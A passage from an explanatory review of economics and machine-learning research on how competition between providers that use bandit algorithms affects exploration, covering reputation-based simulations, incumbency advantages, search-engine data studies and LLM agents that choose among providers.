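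In these models, as Mansour, Slivkins and Wu acknowledge, a softer choice rule means both weaker competition and less rational users. Taken literally, the models imply that a regulator who wanted better algorithms under HardMax would have to make some users less careful. A more useful interpretation is that a provider needs some source of data that does not depend on being the best today. Random users are one such source. A head start is another, and it produces its own inverted U in simulations.

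### A different inverted U in economics

The best-known evidence for an inverted U comes from *Competition and Innovation*, in which Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how small profits were relative to sales. Across 17 industries, innovation rose with competition until profit margins shrank to about 5%, then fell as competition increased further. The pattern held when they used privatizations, the European single market and merger rulings to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused.

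In their explanation, two firms in each industry spend money on research to get one step ahead. When the firms are level, stronger competition reduces what they earn without an innovation, so they spend more on research to escape the competition. When one firm is behind, stronger competition reduces what it would earn by catching up, so it spends less. Competition also affects how common each situation is. Where competition is weak, level firms have little reason to innovate, so industries stay level for a long time and stronger competition increases research overall. Where competition is already strong, one firm soon gets ahead and the other is slow to catch up, so stronger competition reduces research overall.

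In that model, a better technology always helps the firm that has it, so the firm only has to decide whether the benefit justifies the research cost. In the model of Aridor and colleagues, the better algorithm is free but can still ruin a provider, because its benefits come late and users judge providers now. The two models predict a relationship of the same shape but have little else in common. The British data are therefore not evidence about whether competition discourages exploration, and the profit margins used to measure competition have no counterpart in a model without prices.

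The older finding is also not fully settled. Griffith, a co-author of the 2005 paper, and Van Reenen reviewed later work in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (2021). They concluded that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well", though on average the relationship is more positive than negative. Their review also lists contrary results, including a negative relationship in American data and a reanalysis of the original estimates that found a positive relationship before 1982 and none afterwards.

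### A provider with no reason to please its users

At the low-competition end of the curve, users pick each provider with equal probability, whatever the providers do. A provider that cares only about market share therefore gains nothing by choosing one algorithm over another. The same is true of a monopolist whose users have no alternative.

This end of the curve depends entirely on the provider's objective, since a monopolist that cared about its users would choose the best algorithm. Suppose providers earn money in proportion to their users' rewards, perhaps because satisfied users click on more ads. In the two-option example, a provider guaranteed 500 users would then earn about 12% more with Thompson sampling than with greedy, since its total reward would be about 350 instead of 312. It would explore even though it had no competition for those users. The left half of the inverted U would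 disappear, and within this family of models, less competition would mean better algorithms.

In economics, Kenneth Arrow similarly argued that a monopolist has less reason to innovate because new profits partly replace profits it already earns. Griffith and Van Reenen explain the idea by comparing a monopolist with a competitive firm that would become a monopolist if it innovated. The competitive firm would gain the whole monopoly profit, while the existing monopolist would gain only the increase. The market-share model makes the much stronger assumption that a monopolist gains nothing from innovating.

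The assumption also requires that users always use some provider. Aridor and colleagues consider this plausible for free, ad-supported services such as Yelp or Google, where a mediocre service is still better than none. If some users would give up on a mediocre service, even a monopolist focused on market share would have a reason to improve.

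## Simulated competition in which users follow reputations

The theorems on competition assume that users work out what each provider offers from the prior and the two algorithms, which few real people could do. Most people rely on reviews, what friends tell them and their own past visits. Aridor and colleagues therefore built a second model, in which users know only how well each provider has done recently. A provider's results affect its reputation, which affects whether users choose it and so whether it gets further results. They considered this model too hard to analyse, so they simulated it. The theoretical model can be analysed but is slow to simulate, because the time needed grows with the square of the number of users.

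### The reputation model

Each provider has a *reputation score*, the average reward of the last 100 users who chose it. Each user goes to the provider with the higher score and tosses a coin if the scores are equal. This is HardMax with scores in place of expected rewards. Before the competition starts, each provider serves T0 warm-up users, who have no choice of provider, where T0 is 20, 250 or 500. Then 2,000 users arrive one by one and choose. Aridor and colleagues chose 2,000 because by then the algorithms' performance starts to level off, although the algorithms are still learning.

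Both providers face the same ten options, and each try pays 0 or 1. The simulations use three types of problem:

- **Needle-in-Haystack:** one option pays off 70% of the time and the other nine 50%.
- **Uniform:** each option's average is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75.
- **Heavy-Tail:** each option's average comes from a distribution with a lot of weight near 0 and 1. About 18% of options average above 0.9, and as many average below 0.1.

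For each type, Aridor and colleagues drew 1,000 problems. They also drew every option's reward in each round in advance and reused these rewards for every pair of algorithms, so that no algorithm could do better through luckier draws.

Each provider uses greedy, epsilon-greedy (with a random pick for 5% of users) or Thompson sampling. No algorithm is given the true distribution of the averages. All three start by treating every average between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so they estimate an option's value as (successes + 1) / (tries + 2). An untried option scores ½, and an option that has succeeded on its only try scores 2/3. Greedy therefore stays with an option as long as its successes outnumber its failures. If an option's true average μ is above ½, the probability that its successes outnumber its failures after every try is 2μ − 1. When greedy first tries an option that averages 0.95,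 it therefore has at least a 90% chance of settling on it permanently. For the 0.7 option in Needle-in-Haystack, that chance may be only 40%.

This greedy algorithm is weaker than the one in the theorems, which is given the true prior. Aridor and colleagues give this as the main reason why greedy always wins under HardMax in theory but not in the simulations.

### Market shares when both providers start together

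The table shows the average share of the 2,000 users who chose the provider named first. The 95% confidence intervals extend 0.01 to 0.03 on either side of the averages.

| Pair of algorithms | Problem type | T0 = 20 | T0 = 250 | T0 = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling against greedy | Heavy-Tail | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| | Uniform | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| | Needle-in-Haystack | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
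| Thompson sampling against epsilon-greedy | Heavy-Tail | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| | Uniform | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| | Needle-in-Haystack | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Greedy against epsilon-greedy | Heavy-Tail | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| | Uniform | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| | Needle-in-Haystack | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The 2019 version of the simulations has slightly different figures (0.29, 0.46 and 0.64 for Thompson sampling against greedy at T0 = 20) but the same pattern.

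Aridor and colleagues then let each provider pick one of the three algorithms. They assume that a provider picks the simpler one when two do equally well, because it is cheaper to deploy. With a warm-up of 20 users, both providers choose greedy on Heavy-Tail and Uniform, as in the theorem, and Thompson sampling on Needle-in-Haystack.

With a warm-up of 500, Thompson sampling has the highest average share against every rival on all three types of problem. On Uniform problems with an intermediate warm-up of 250, epsilon-greedy does best against each of the three algorithms, though only by margins about the size of the error. So whether competition rewards exploration depends on how much each provider has learned when users begin to compare them, and on how much exploration hurts its early performance.

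### The early period in which exploration hurts

When each algorithm runs alone and has enough users, average reputation ranks the algorithms in the same order as long-run regret, with Thompson sampling best and greedy worst. To explain the market shares, Aridor and colleagues use *relative reputation*, the fraction of problems in which one algorithm has a higher reputation than another at a given moment. They calculate it by running the two algorithms separately on the same 1,000 problems.

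On Uniform and Heavy-Tail, Thompson sampling's relative reputation against greedy starts below one half and later rises above it, so greedy has the better score in most problems in the early rounds. Needle-in-Haystack has no such period.

The second warm-up user shows where the difference comes from. The first user gets an arbitrary option under either algorithm. If it pays off, greedy gives it to the second user as well. Thompson sampling does so with probability only 2/11, because any of the nine untried options could be better. If it doesn't pay off, greedy moves on, and Thompson sampling nearly always does too. Averaging over the true distribution of problems gives:

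| Expected reward of the second user | Greedy | Thompson sampling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-Tail | 0.614 | 0.519 | 0.095 |
| Uniform | 0.521 | 0.503 | 0.017 |
| Needle-in-Haystack | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.003 |

On Heavy-Tail, one success is strong evidence that an option is good, and some of the others are terrible, so moving on loses a lot of reward. On Needle-in-Haystack, nine of the ten options are equally good, so moving on loses almost no reward until the provider has found the tenth. Aridor and colleagues give similar reasons, noting that Thompson sampling finds the best option faster on Needle-in-Haystack and that no option there is very bad.

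A longer warm-up helps Thompson sampling because more of its poor early results come before users start comparing reputation scores. On Heavy-Tail, a warm-up of 250 users raises its market share against greedy from 0.31 to 0.72. The warm-up users still get those poor results, but they can't switch to the competitor.

### The death spiral

In this model, a provider that falls behind gets no users, so its score stays fixed while the leader's keeps changing. Users switch only if the leader's last 100 results are worse than its rival's fixed score, which may never happen if the leader is improving.

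Aridor and colleagues measure how soon this sets in by the last round in which a user chooses a different provider from the user before. They call it the *effective end of game*, since every later user makes the same choice. For Thompson sampling against greedy, the mean over the 1,000 problems is as follows, with the median in brackets:

| Problem type | T0 = 20 | T0 = 250 | T0 = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
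| Heavy-Tail | 68 (0) | 560 (8.5) | 610 (86.5) |
| Uniform | 260 (0) | 780 (676.5) | 880 (897.5) |
| Needle-in-Haystack | 180 (30) | 380 (0) | 550 (6.5) |

A median of 0 means that in at least half of the problems, all 2,000 users went to the same provider. So on Heavy-Tail with a warm-up of 20, each provider's 20 warm-up results usually decided the whole competition. The means are much higher than the medians because some contests last a long time.

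The variance of market shares confirms that the winner takes nearly all the users. In a separate run on Heavy-Tail with the same warm-up, Thompson sampling's share against greedy averaged 0.29, with a variance of 0.20. If one provider had won every user in each problem, the variance would have been 0.29 × 0.71, or about 0.21. So the average mostly reflects Thompson sampling winning the entire market in about 29% of the problems, rather than keeping about 29% of the users in each.

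Chance has a large effect on which provider wins. If two providers both pay off half the time, the gap between their scores after 20 users each has a standard deviation of about 0.16, which is larger than the difference between most pairs of good options on Uniform. Users as a group choose between providers the way the greedy algorithm chooses between options. If a provider's score is too high by luck, it attracts users whose results bring the score down, but if the score is too low by luck, it attracts nobody and the score stays too low.

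The effective end of game measures when a market locks in, but not whether it locked in on the right provider. Aridor and colleagues say that it typically comes when the better algorithm loses. On Needle-in-Haystack, though, half of the contests between Thompson sampling and greedy effectively end within 30 rounds, and Thompson sampling wins about two-thirds of the users.

The spiral is also much weaker after a long warm-up. On Uniform with 500 warm-up users, half of the contests were still undecided after almost 900 of the 2,000 rounds. In a run on Heavy-Tail with three options and 5,000 rounds, the median contest between the same pair was decided at round 0 with a warm-up of 20 and at about round 3,000 with a warm-up of 500.

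### Why the better average reputation can lose

Aridor and colleagues found that the provider with the better average reputation does not always win, even after a long warm-up. On Heavy-Tail, epsilon-greedy has a higher average reputation than greedy, but greedy gets 56% to 63% of the market against it at every warm-up length. With three options and 5,000 rounds, greedy gets 60% or 61%.

The two-option example shows how this can happen. The four combinations of A's and B's values are equally likely. Suppose the warm-up is long enough for each algorithm to have learned all it is going to learn. Epsilon-greedy with a random pick for a tenth of users then serves the worse option 5% of the time. The average reputations are:

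| Value of A | Value of B | Greedy | Epsilon-greedy | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.885 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.4 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.6775 | 0.7 |

Greedy scores higher than epsilon-greedy in three of the four cases, by 0.03 or less, but trails by 0.285 in the fourth, so epsilon-greedy has the better average. Users choose the higher score regardless of the margin, so greedy wins three-quarters of the markets. Thompson sampling ties with greedy in three cases and wins the fourth, for an expected share of 62.5% against greedy, and it beats epsilon-greedy in all four. The simulated shares on Heavy-Tail with long warm-ups have the same order.

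Aridor and colleagues found the same pattern in the simulations. After 500 rounds on Needle-in-Haystack, greedy has either found the best option and does slightly better than Thompson sampling, or is stuck on a worse option and does much worse. Its scores therefore form two separate clusters, and the average isn't typical of either. For this reason they prefer relative reputation as a predictor, since it counts how often one algorithm beats the other and ignores by how much.

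In the two-option example, greedy's victory over epsilon-greedy is good for users. Users who follow reputations end up with greedy in the three cases where it is better and with epsilon-greedy in the fourth. They average 0.696, more than either provider offers alone. But epsilon-greedy gets only a quarter of the market, so a provider that wants market share would switch to greedy. Users would then have two identical providers and get 0.625.

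### Why more greedy providers do not help

Aridor and colleagues found that users do about equally well with one greedy provider and with two. When they added more greedy providers, all starting at the same time, users' total reward stayed the same or fell slightly. Competition should help in principle, because two greedy providers that learn separately are less likely to both get stuck on a bad option than a single provider is to get stuck on one, and users who can see which provider is doing better can choose it.

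They do not fully explain this result, but they report that users keep switching for longer when there are more providers, although one might expect a lucky provider to take over sooner. The frozen scores may be the reason. The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, and it tends to be more inflated when there are more scores. The leader then performs worse than its score, the score drops below the next one, and users move to a provider whose own score was probably partly luck. Each provider also learns from only a fraction of the users and repeats trials that its rivals have already made. The benefit of choosing among several providers may be smaller than these losses.

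In the two-option example there is no benefit at all, because every greedy provider misses B in the same cases.

### Random users in the simulations

Aridor and colleagues also ran a version in which 10% of users choose a provider by tossing a coin and the rest follow reputations. Half of the coin-tossers are expected to pick the worse provider, so the theory's e₀, the probability that a user does so, is 0.05. A provider that is permanently ahead can therefore expect at most 95% of users.

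The table shows Thompson sampling's share against greedy after a warm-up of 20:

| Problem type | After 2,000 users | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-Tail, no random users | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Heavy-Tail, 10% random | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Uniform, 10% random | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Needle-in-Haystack, 10% random | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Without random users, another 8,000 users change nothing on Heavy-Tail because the market locked in long before. With random users, Thompson sampling recovers. The market shares count every user since the start, so they understate Thompson sampling's current position. About 86% of the last 5,000 users on Heavy-Tail chose it.

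Random users give each provider a warm-up spread over the whole game. Each provider can count on about 100 of them in the first 2,000 rounds and about 500 in 10,000, even if all other users avoid it. Thompson sampling needs enough of them to get through the early period when it performs badly. On Uniform, it does not overtake greedy until some time after the 5,000th user. Aridor and colleagues conclude that a modest share of random users makes little difference over a short period.

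Random users help whichever provider is behind, since even a weak learner can find the best option if it keeps getting users. On Needle-in-Haystack, the greedy provider is behind more often. With random users, Thompson sampling gets 55% of the first 2,000 users on that problem, compared with 68% in the main simulations without them.

Random users also make the outcome depend less on chance. With them, the variance of Thompson sampling's share against greedy on Heavy-Tail falls from 0.15 after 2,000 users to 0.026 after 10,000. Without them, it stays at about 0.2. Epsilon-greedy gains less. Its share against greedy on Heavy-Tail rises from 40% to 48% over the same period, so greedy may still be slightly ahead after 10,000 users.

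### Software agents that choose by past results

In 2026, several groups ran experiments in which a program based on a large language model (LLM) chooses among providers for a user, often using a record of past results. The providers in these experiments do not try out options to find the best one, so the experiments are evidence only about the users' side of the reputation model, such as how strongly choices depend on a record and whether a provider with a poor or empty record still gets chosen.

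Keeping a record of platforms' past claims can greatly change which platforms are chosen. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates online shopping with product data from Amazon. A user's agent sends a request to six platforms, each platform replies with one product and a written recommendation, and the agent ranks the best three for the user. Two platforms stress evidence and drawbacks, two give a balanced account, and two exaggerate without inventing facts. When the agent had no record, the exaggerating platforms, which made a third of the offers, took first place 73% to 78% of the time. When the agent kept notes on whether each platform's earlier claims had held up after a purchase, that share fell to between 36% and 41%.

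Users also became about 5.8 percentage points more likely to buy the product that the real customer behind the data had rated highly. An LLM played the platforms, the agent and the user, and wrote the reviews, so the size of these effects in a real market is uncertain.

Each agent keeps its own records and adds to them only when its user buys something, whereas the simulations of Aridor and colleagues use a public score. Two agents can therefore favor different platforms, and a platform that has an unlucky start with one user doesn't necessarily lose all the others. If agents pooled their records, they would be closer to the reputation model and its death spiral. Hong and colleagues note that a real system would need to let new or improving platforms build up a record.

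Agents that see providers' track records may settle on one provider too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an LLM assign 50 arithmetic questions in a row, each to one of two other agents. One agent answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the LLM saw how often it had used each agent and how well each had done. In 30 runs per model, the LLM tended to pick one agent within the first few rounds and stay with it, sometimes the worse one. A standard bandit algorithm, run for comparison, mostly ended up with the better agent.

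The three models were Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5, so newer models may behave differently. If they behave the same way, software agents would avoid a provider with a bad start about as strongly as HardMax users do, and exploring in the early rounds would be very risky.

Providers that users first pass over can still gain customers if the most popular provider is full. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated 50 LLM agents that each choose among 20 freight carriers every day for 30 days. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to the same carrier. It could not serve them all, and its price rose, so agents turned to others, including cheap carriers with no ratings. Within the 30 days, those newcomers' ratings came close to their true quality. Capacity limits and prices brought customers to the newcomers, as random users do in the model of Aridor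 and colleagues, but the carriers' quality was fixed, so serving more customers could not improve it. A search engine or news site rarely runs out of capacity and often charges nothing, so these mechanisms are usually missing there.

Having more platforms to check also has a drawback. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models platforms that can overstate how good an item is. Each user's agent lowers its trust in a platform by the amount of overstatement it has seen there, and it learns only about the platform it has just used. Suppose 32 platforms all claim the maximum value of 1, but the user's old platform is really worth 0.5, one other is worth 1, and the remaining 30 are worth nothing. After 16 rounds, the user has received at most 0.094 per round on average, compared with 0.5 from staying with the old platform. The number of rounds needed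 to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms.

Zheng and colleagues also simulated platforms that use a bandit algorithm themselves, which is the part of their work closest to competition between learning providers. But these platforms choose among five levels of exaggeration, and the items they recommend don't get better. With 16 platforms and 4,096 rounds, users whose agents tracked overstatement did better than if they had stayed with their old platform, by an average of 0.048 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, although about a third did worse. Without tracking, users did worse than if they had stayed, by an average of 0.039. In a version based on Amazon data, users did slightly better with tracking than without it, but on average no better than if they had stayed.

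## Simulated competition in which one provider starts first

Aridor and colleagues also simulated competition in which one provider, the *incumbent*, serves users alone before the other, the *entrant*, arrives. The incumbent gets X extra warm-up users before the usual 20, with X = 200 in the main results. The rest of the model is the same as when both providers start together, and the 2,000 users who follow still go to the provider with the higher reputation score.

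### Market shares after a head start

This table shows the entrant's average share of the 2,000 users on Heavy-Tail, the problem type with many very good and very bad options. The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.03 on either side.

| Entrant's algorithm | Incumbent uses Thompson sampling | Incumbent uses epsilon-greedy | Incumbent uses greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.003 | 0.083 | 0.17 |
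| Epsilon-greedy | 0.045 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Greedy | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The incumbent loses the fewest users with Thompson sampling, and the entrant wins the most with the greedy algorithm, whatever the other provider does. So the incumbent explores, the entrant doesn't, and the entrant gets 12% of users. When the two start together after 20 warm-up users each, the greedy provider gets 69% of users against one using Thompson sampling.

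Thompson sampling is the incumbent's dominant strategy on all three problem types if its head start, X, is large enough. On Uniform, a head start of 200 users is barely enough, because epsilon-greedy does about as well against some entrants. Greedy is the entrant's weakly dominant strategy on Heavy-Tail and Uniform. On Needle-in-Haystack, where exploring barely hurts performance even at the start, the entrant does better with Thompson sampling. Against an incumbent that uses Thompson sampling, the entrant gets a 17% market share with Thompson sampling and 9% with greedy.

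When the incumbent has a head start of only 50 users on Heavy-Tail, a greedy entrant gets a 39% market share against Thompson sampling but 33% against greedy. The incumbent therefore also prefers greedy, and neither provider explores.

### Why exploring costs less without a rival

Aridor and colleagues explain that an incumbent's reputation doesn't matter until the entrant arrives. Until then, the incumbent faces an ordinary bandit problem and wants to be as good as possible by the time competition starts.

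After a head start of 200 users, the incumbent has served 220, but its reputation score covers only the last 100. The first 120 results, which include most of its worst trials, no longer affect the score, but the algorithm still has the data. After a head start of 50, the incumbent has served only 70 users, and its score includes all of them. This is probably part of why a head start of 50 is too small, although the incumbent has also learned less by then.

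A longer head start helps an incumbent that explores much more than one that doesn't. The table shows a greedy entrant's share on Heavy-Tail:

| Incumbent's algorithm | X = 50 | X = 200 | X = 300 | X = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.097 | 0.091 |
| Greedy | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The greedy algorithm often settles on an option early, and further users then mostly confirm what it already knows about that option.

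In the two-option example, where users work out expected rewards instead of following reputations, Thompson sampling without a head start never gets a user when competing with a greedy rival. With a head start of one user, it gets every later user, because the next user expects a reward of 0.588 from it and at most 0.5 from an entrant without data. An incumbent with the BIC schedule needs a head start of two users, because its second user expects only 0.5 and its third expects 0.6.

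A greedy incumbent with a head start of one user would also win everybody, by offering 0.525 and then 0.625, so it has no reason to explore. In the simulations, the entrant has its own warm-up results and scores are noisy, so a greedy incumbent on Heavy-Tail loses 30% of users to a greedy entrant. Exploring reduces that loss to 12%, which gives the incumbent a reason to explore.

### Separating data from reputation

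A head start gives the incumbent both data and an established reputation. Aridor and colleagues ran two more experiments to separate them. In the data-only experiment, the incumbent keeps what it learned from its 200 extra users, but their results don't count towards its score. In the reputation-only experiment, the results count, but the algorithm forgets them. The table shows a greedy entrant's share on Heavy-Tail in each case:

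| Incumbent's algorithm | No head start | Reputation only | Data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Greedy | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Each advantage is large on its own, and their effects overlap. Against an incumbent that uses Thompson sampling, the entrant loses 35 percentage points to reputation alone and 54 to data alone, but only 57 to both. Either advantage can bring the incumbent its first users, who then give it the other.

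An incumbent's data advantage matters more than its reputation advantage when it uses Thompson sampling, and about as much otherwise. Aridor and colleagues suggest that Thompson sampling collects better data from the same number of users, but that trying more options lowers its reputation score in the short run. When the incumbent starts with data from 200 users and no reputation advantage, a greedy entrant gets 33% of the market against a greedy incumbent and 15% against one using Thompson sampling. Both incumbents have data from the same number of users, so the difference comes from which options those users tried. The effects of data and reputation are closer on the other two problem types. On Needle-in-Haystack, for example, a greedy entrant gets 18% in the data-only experiment and 19% in the reputation-only one.

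The reputation-only column also shows that an incumbent facing a greedy entrant does no better with Thompson sampling than with greedy. So on Heavy-Tail, the incumbent has a reason to explore only if it can keep the data.

### Users' welfare and the second inverted U

To compare market structures, Aridor and colleagues added up the regret of all users, including those served before competition starts. They assumed that providers use their equilibrium algorithms. A monopolist uses the greedy algorithm, as do both providers when they start together. When one provider starts first, it uses Thompson sampling and the later entrant uses the greedy algorithm. Of these three cases, total regret is lowest when one provider starts first, and it is almost as low as if a single provider served everyone with Thompson sampling. Monopoly and simultaneous entry lead to similar, higher regret.

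Aridor and colleagues interpret these simulation results as a second inverted-U relationship between competition and exploration. A monopolist faces the least competition and chooses the greedy algorithm. An incumbent faces somewhat more and chooses Thompson sampling. Late entrants and providers that start at the same time face the most, and they also choose the greedy algorithm.

The left end of this curve depends on the assumption that a monopolist, which gets every user anyway, picks the greedy algorithm because it is the easiest to deploy. A monopolist that used Thompson sampling would serve users about as well as the market with a head start does. The right end depends on the problem, and on Needle-in-Haystack, providers that start together choose Thompson sampling, so the welfare ranking doesn't hold there.

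The curve also places the incumbent and the entrant at different levels of competition, although they are in the same market, because they face different amounts of competition while they are still learning.

### Whether incumbency helps innovation

Aridor and colleagues conclude that incumbency is good for innovation and welfare and creates a barrier to entry. Both effects appear in their simulations, but the barrier protects bad incumbents as well as good ones. If the incumbent has explored well, users lose little when an entrant fails, because both providers choose among the same ten options. But a greedy incumbent keeps 83% of users on Heavy-Tail against an entrant that uses Thompson sampling, compared with 69% without the head start.

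The two effects can also work against each other. In the simulations, the entrant always arrives, and the incumbent picks its algorithm accordingly. A real company that expected to win only 12% of the market might not enter at all. If the incumbent knew this, it would be in a monopolist's position and would have no reason to explore for the sake of market share.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a theory by Jens Prüfer, one of its co-authors, and Christoph Schottmüller that reaches a similar conclusion. In that theory, data about users make innovation cheaper, so a dominant company can quickly copy a smaller rival's better product. Investors foresee this and don't fund the rival, and the dominant company then has less need to innovate as well.

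Making the incumbent share its data would lower the barrier to entry, but it might also weaken the incentive to explore. In the reputation-only experiment, which gives a rough idea of the effect, a greedy entrant's market share against Thompson sampling rises from 12% to 34%, and the incumbent no longer gains from exploring. The comparison is imperfect because that experiment deletes the incumbent's data, whereas a sharing rule would give the entrant a copy, so the entrant's users would benefit too.

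All of these results assume that the options never change. If they changed, old data would become less useful and a head start would matter less. Aridor and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Diminishing returns and small leads

Some economists doubt that data can protect an incumbent, because each additional piece of data helps less than the one before. Hal Varian, an economist at Google, discusses these diminishing returns in *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization* (2017). In remarks that eWeek reported, he explained that the accuracy of an estimate grows with the square root of the sample size, so doubling the accuracy takes four times as much data. Patrick Bajari and co-authors found that predictions from Amazon's data also improved by less and less as the history grew longer.

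Aridor and colleagues reply that this work studies learning without competition. In their simulations, even a small lead in data can grow into a large lead in market share. The incumbent's extra data make its choices slightly better, which raises its score and can send the entrant into a death spiral. On Heavy-Tail, for example, a head start of 50 users, 2.5% of the 2,000 who follow, gives a greedy incumbent 67% of the market against an identical greedy entrant.

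The two positions are compatible. The simulated algorithms also have diminishing returns, since Thompson sampling's loss per user falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of users. The lead still grows because users choose the provider with the higher score, however small the difference. How much a lead in data matters in a real market therefore depends on how much the data improve the service and how strongly users respond to the improvement.

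### How much user data improve web search

Researchers have studied both questions most closely in web search. In April 2020, Klein and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for the same 5,000 queries using 12 different amounts of past user data, from 0.1% to 100% of what it had. People rated the results for 493 of the queries without knowing which search engine they came from.

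For popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20% of the data, and Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was much lower and was still rising with all of the data. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic in the sample.

The square-root rule helps explain the difference when applied to each query separately. Suppose half of users click on a certain result. After 10,000 searches, a search engine's estimate of that rate has a typical error of 0.005, and ten times as much data reduces the error by only about 0.003. After a single search, the error is 0.5, and ten times as much data reduces it by about 0.34. A company can therefore have far more data than it needs on popular queries and far too little on rare ones.

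The experiment probably understates the value of data, because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts. On the other hand, it counts queries as rare if they were rare among Cliqz's users in one week, and Google may have plenty of data on many of them. Klein and colleagues could not tell whether more data would have brought Cliqz up to Google's level. They conclude that making large search engines share data is necessary but probably not sufficient for more competition.

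Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated the value of data for a much larger search engine, Microsoft's Bing. For a year, they followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often users clicked on the top result. Later users of a search term may differ from earlier ones, so the researchers counted only improvements that came from changes in the ranking. Each doubling of the number of searches raised the click rate by a roughly constant amount. They estimate that with Google's data, Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest, partly because it applies results from new search terms to established ones.

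Sen and co-authors (2024) ran an experiment with more than 2.3 million users of a smaller search engine in China that used the market leader's suggestions to produce its own. The researchers cut off access to the leader's suggestions for some users. Klein and colleagues report that clicks on search suggestions fell by 4.6%. This is close to the 5.5% relative gain that Allcott and colleagues predict for Bing, although the first figure concerns suggestions and the second concerns search results.

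These field studies vary how much data a search engine has, or whether it can use a rival's. None of them compares data from deliberate exploration with data from ordinary use, which made the biggest difference to the simulated incumbents.

### How strongly search users respond to quality

Allcott and colleagues also ran an experiment with 2,354 desktop users in the United States, 96% of whom mainly used Google. They paid some Google users to try Bing and, for a subset of them, used a browser extension to reverse the order of Bing's results. This subset rated Bing's quality lower, but Bing's market share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points (standard error 2.9), so the true effect could be zero or as much as 9 points.

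Using their estimate of the value of data, Allcott and colleagues simulated a rule requiring Google to share its data with Bing. Google's share of US desktop search stayed at 88.9%. When they also modeled how more users generate more data and so improve quality, the effects of other policies grew by only about 1%. In the simulations of Aridor and colleagues, by contrast, a tiny lead in score attracts every user.

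Experience with Bing made a much bigger difference. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% switched to Bing. When they offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those stayed with Bing without further payment. Many had underestimated Bing. This resembles the reputation advantage in the simulations, where an entrant that nobody tries can't correct an overly low score. Allcott and colleagues estimate that if everyone judged the two search engines correctly, Google's share would fall by about 9 points.

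These results may not hold for other providers. Bing already has a great deal of data, whereas a company like Cliqz has much more to gain. The participants were also better educated and richer than the average American, and the experiment did not cover phones.

If users respond this weakly to quality, an incumbent can explore at little risk. Allcott and colleagues cite a 2024 US court ruling on internal Google experiments, which suggested that a significant drop in quality would not cost the company significant revenue. But if users respond so weakly, few would switch to Google for a better service, so it would also gain little market share by exploring.

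## Patient users who each commit to one provider

Someone who sets a default search engine or subscribes to a music service may stay for years, and can accept some poor results early on if better ones follow. Jagadeesan and colleagues study competition for such users. They find that patience gives providers a reason to explore, but a provider with many users can still keep them while using a bad algorithm.

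### Choosing a provider for the whole learning period

Two providers face the same bandit problem, and each commits to an algorithm. Then N users simultaneously choose a provider and stay with it for T rounds. In every round, each provider picks an option for each of its users and sees all their rewards before the next round. Users add up their rewards over all rounds and may give later rounds less weight. Each provider wants as many users as possible.

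The results depend on one quantity:

R_A(n) = the expected total reward of one user at a provider that uses algorithm A and has n users, including that one.

For most algorithms, R_A(n) rises with n, because the provider learns from n results per round. A user's best choice therefore depends on which providers the other users choose. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that users end up in a Nash equilibrium and that, if there are several, a provider judges its algorithm by the one that gives it the fewest users.

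### One user

When there is a single user, competition gives that user the best algorithm, the one with the highest R_A(1), in every equilibrium. If neither provider offered it, one of them could win the user by switching to it. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare this to price competition between firms selling identical products, where two firms are enough to give customers the best deal.

In the two-option example, A is worth 0.4 or 0.6 and B is worth 0 or 0.9. A user who will make ten visits expects a total of 0.5 + 0.525 + 8 × 0.625 = 6.025 from a greedy provider and 0.45 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.75 from one that tries B on the first visit. This user would choose the second provider, although the greedy provider wins every user who comes only once.

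### Many users and separate data

Now suppose there are many users and each provider learns only from its own. If more users always make an algorithm better, all users end up at the same provider. To see why, suppose that n₁ users are at provider 1 and n₂ at provider 2, and that nobody wants to move. Then

- users at provider 1 get at least what they would get by joining provider 2, so R₁(n₁) ≥ R₂(n₂ + 1), and
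- users at provider 2 get at least what they would get by joining provider 1, so R₂(n₂) ≥ R₁(n₁ + 1).

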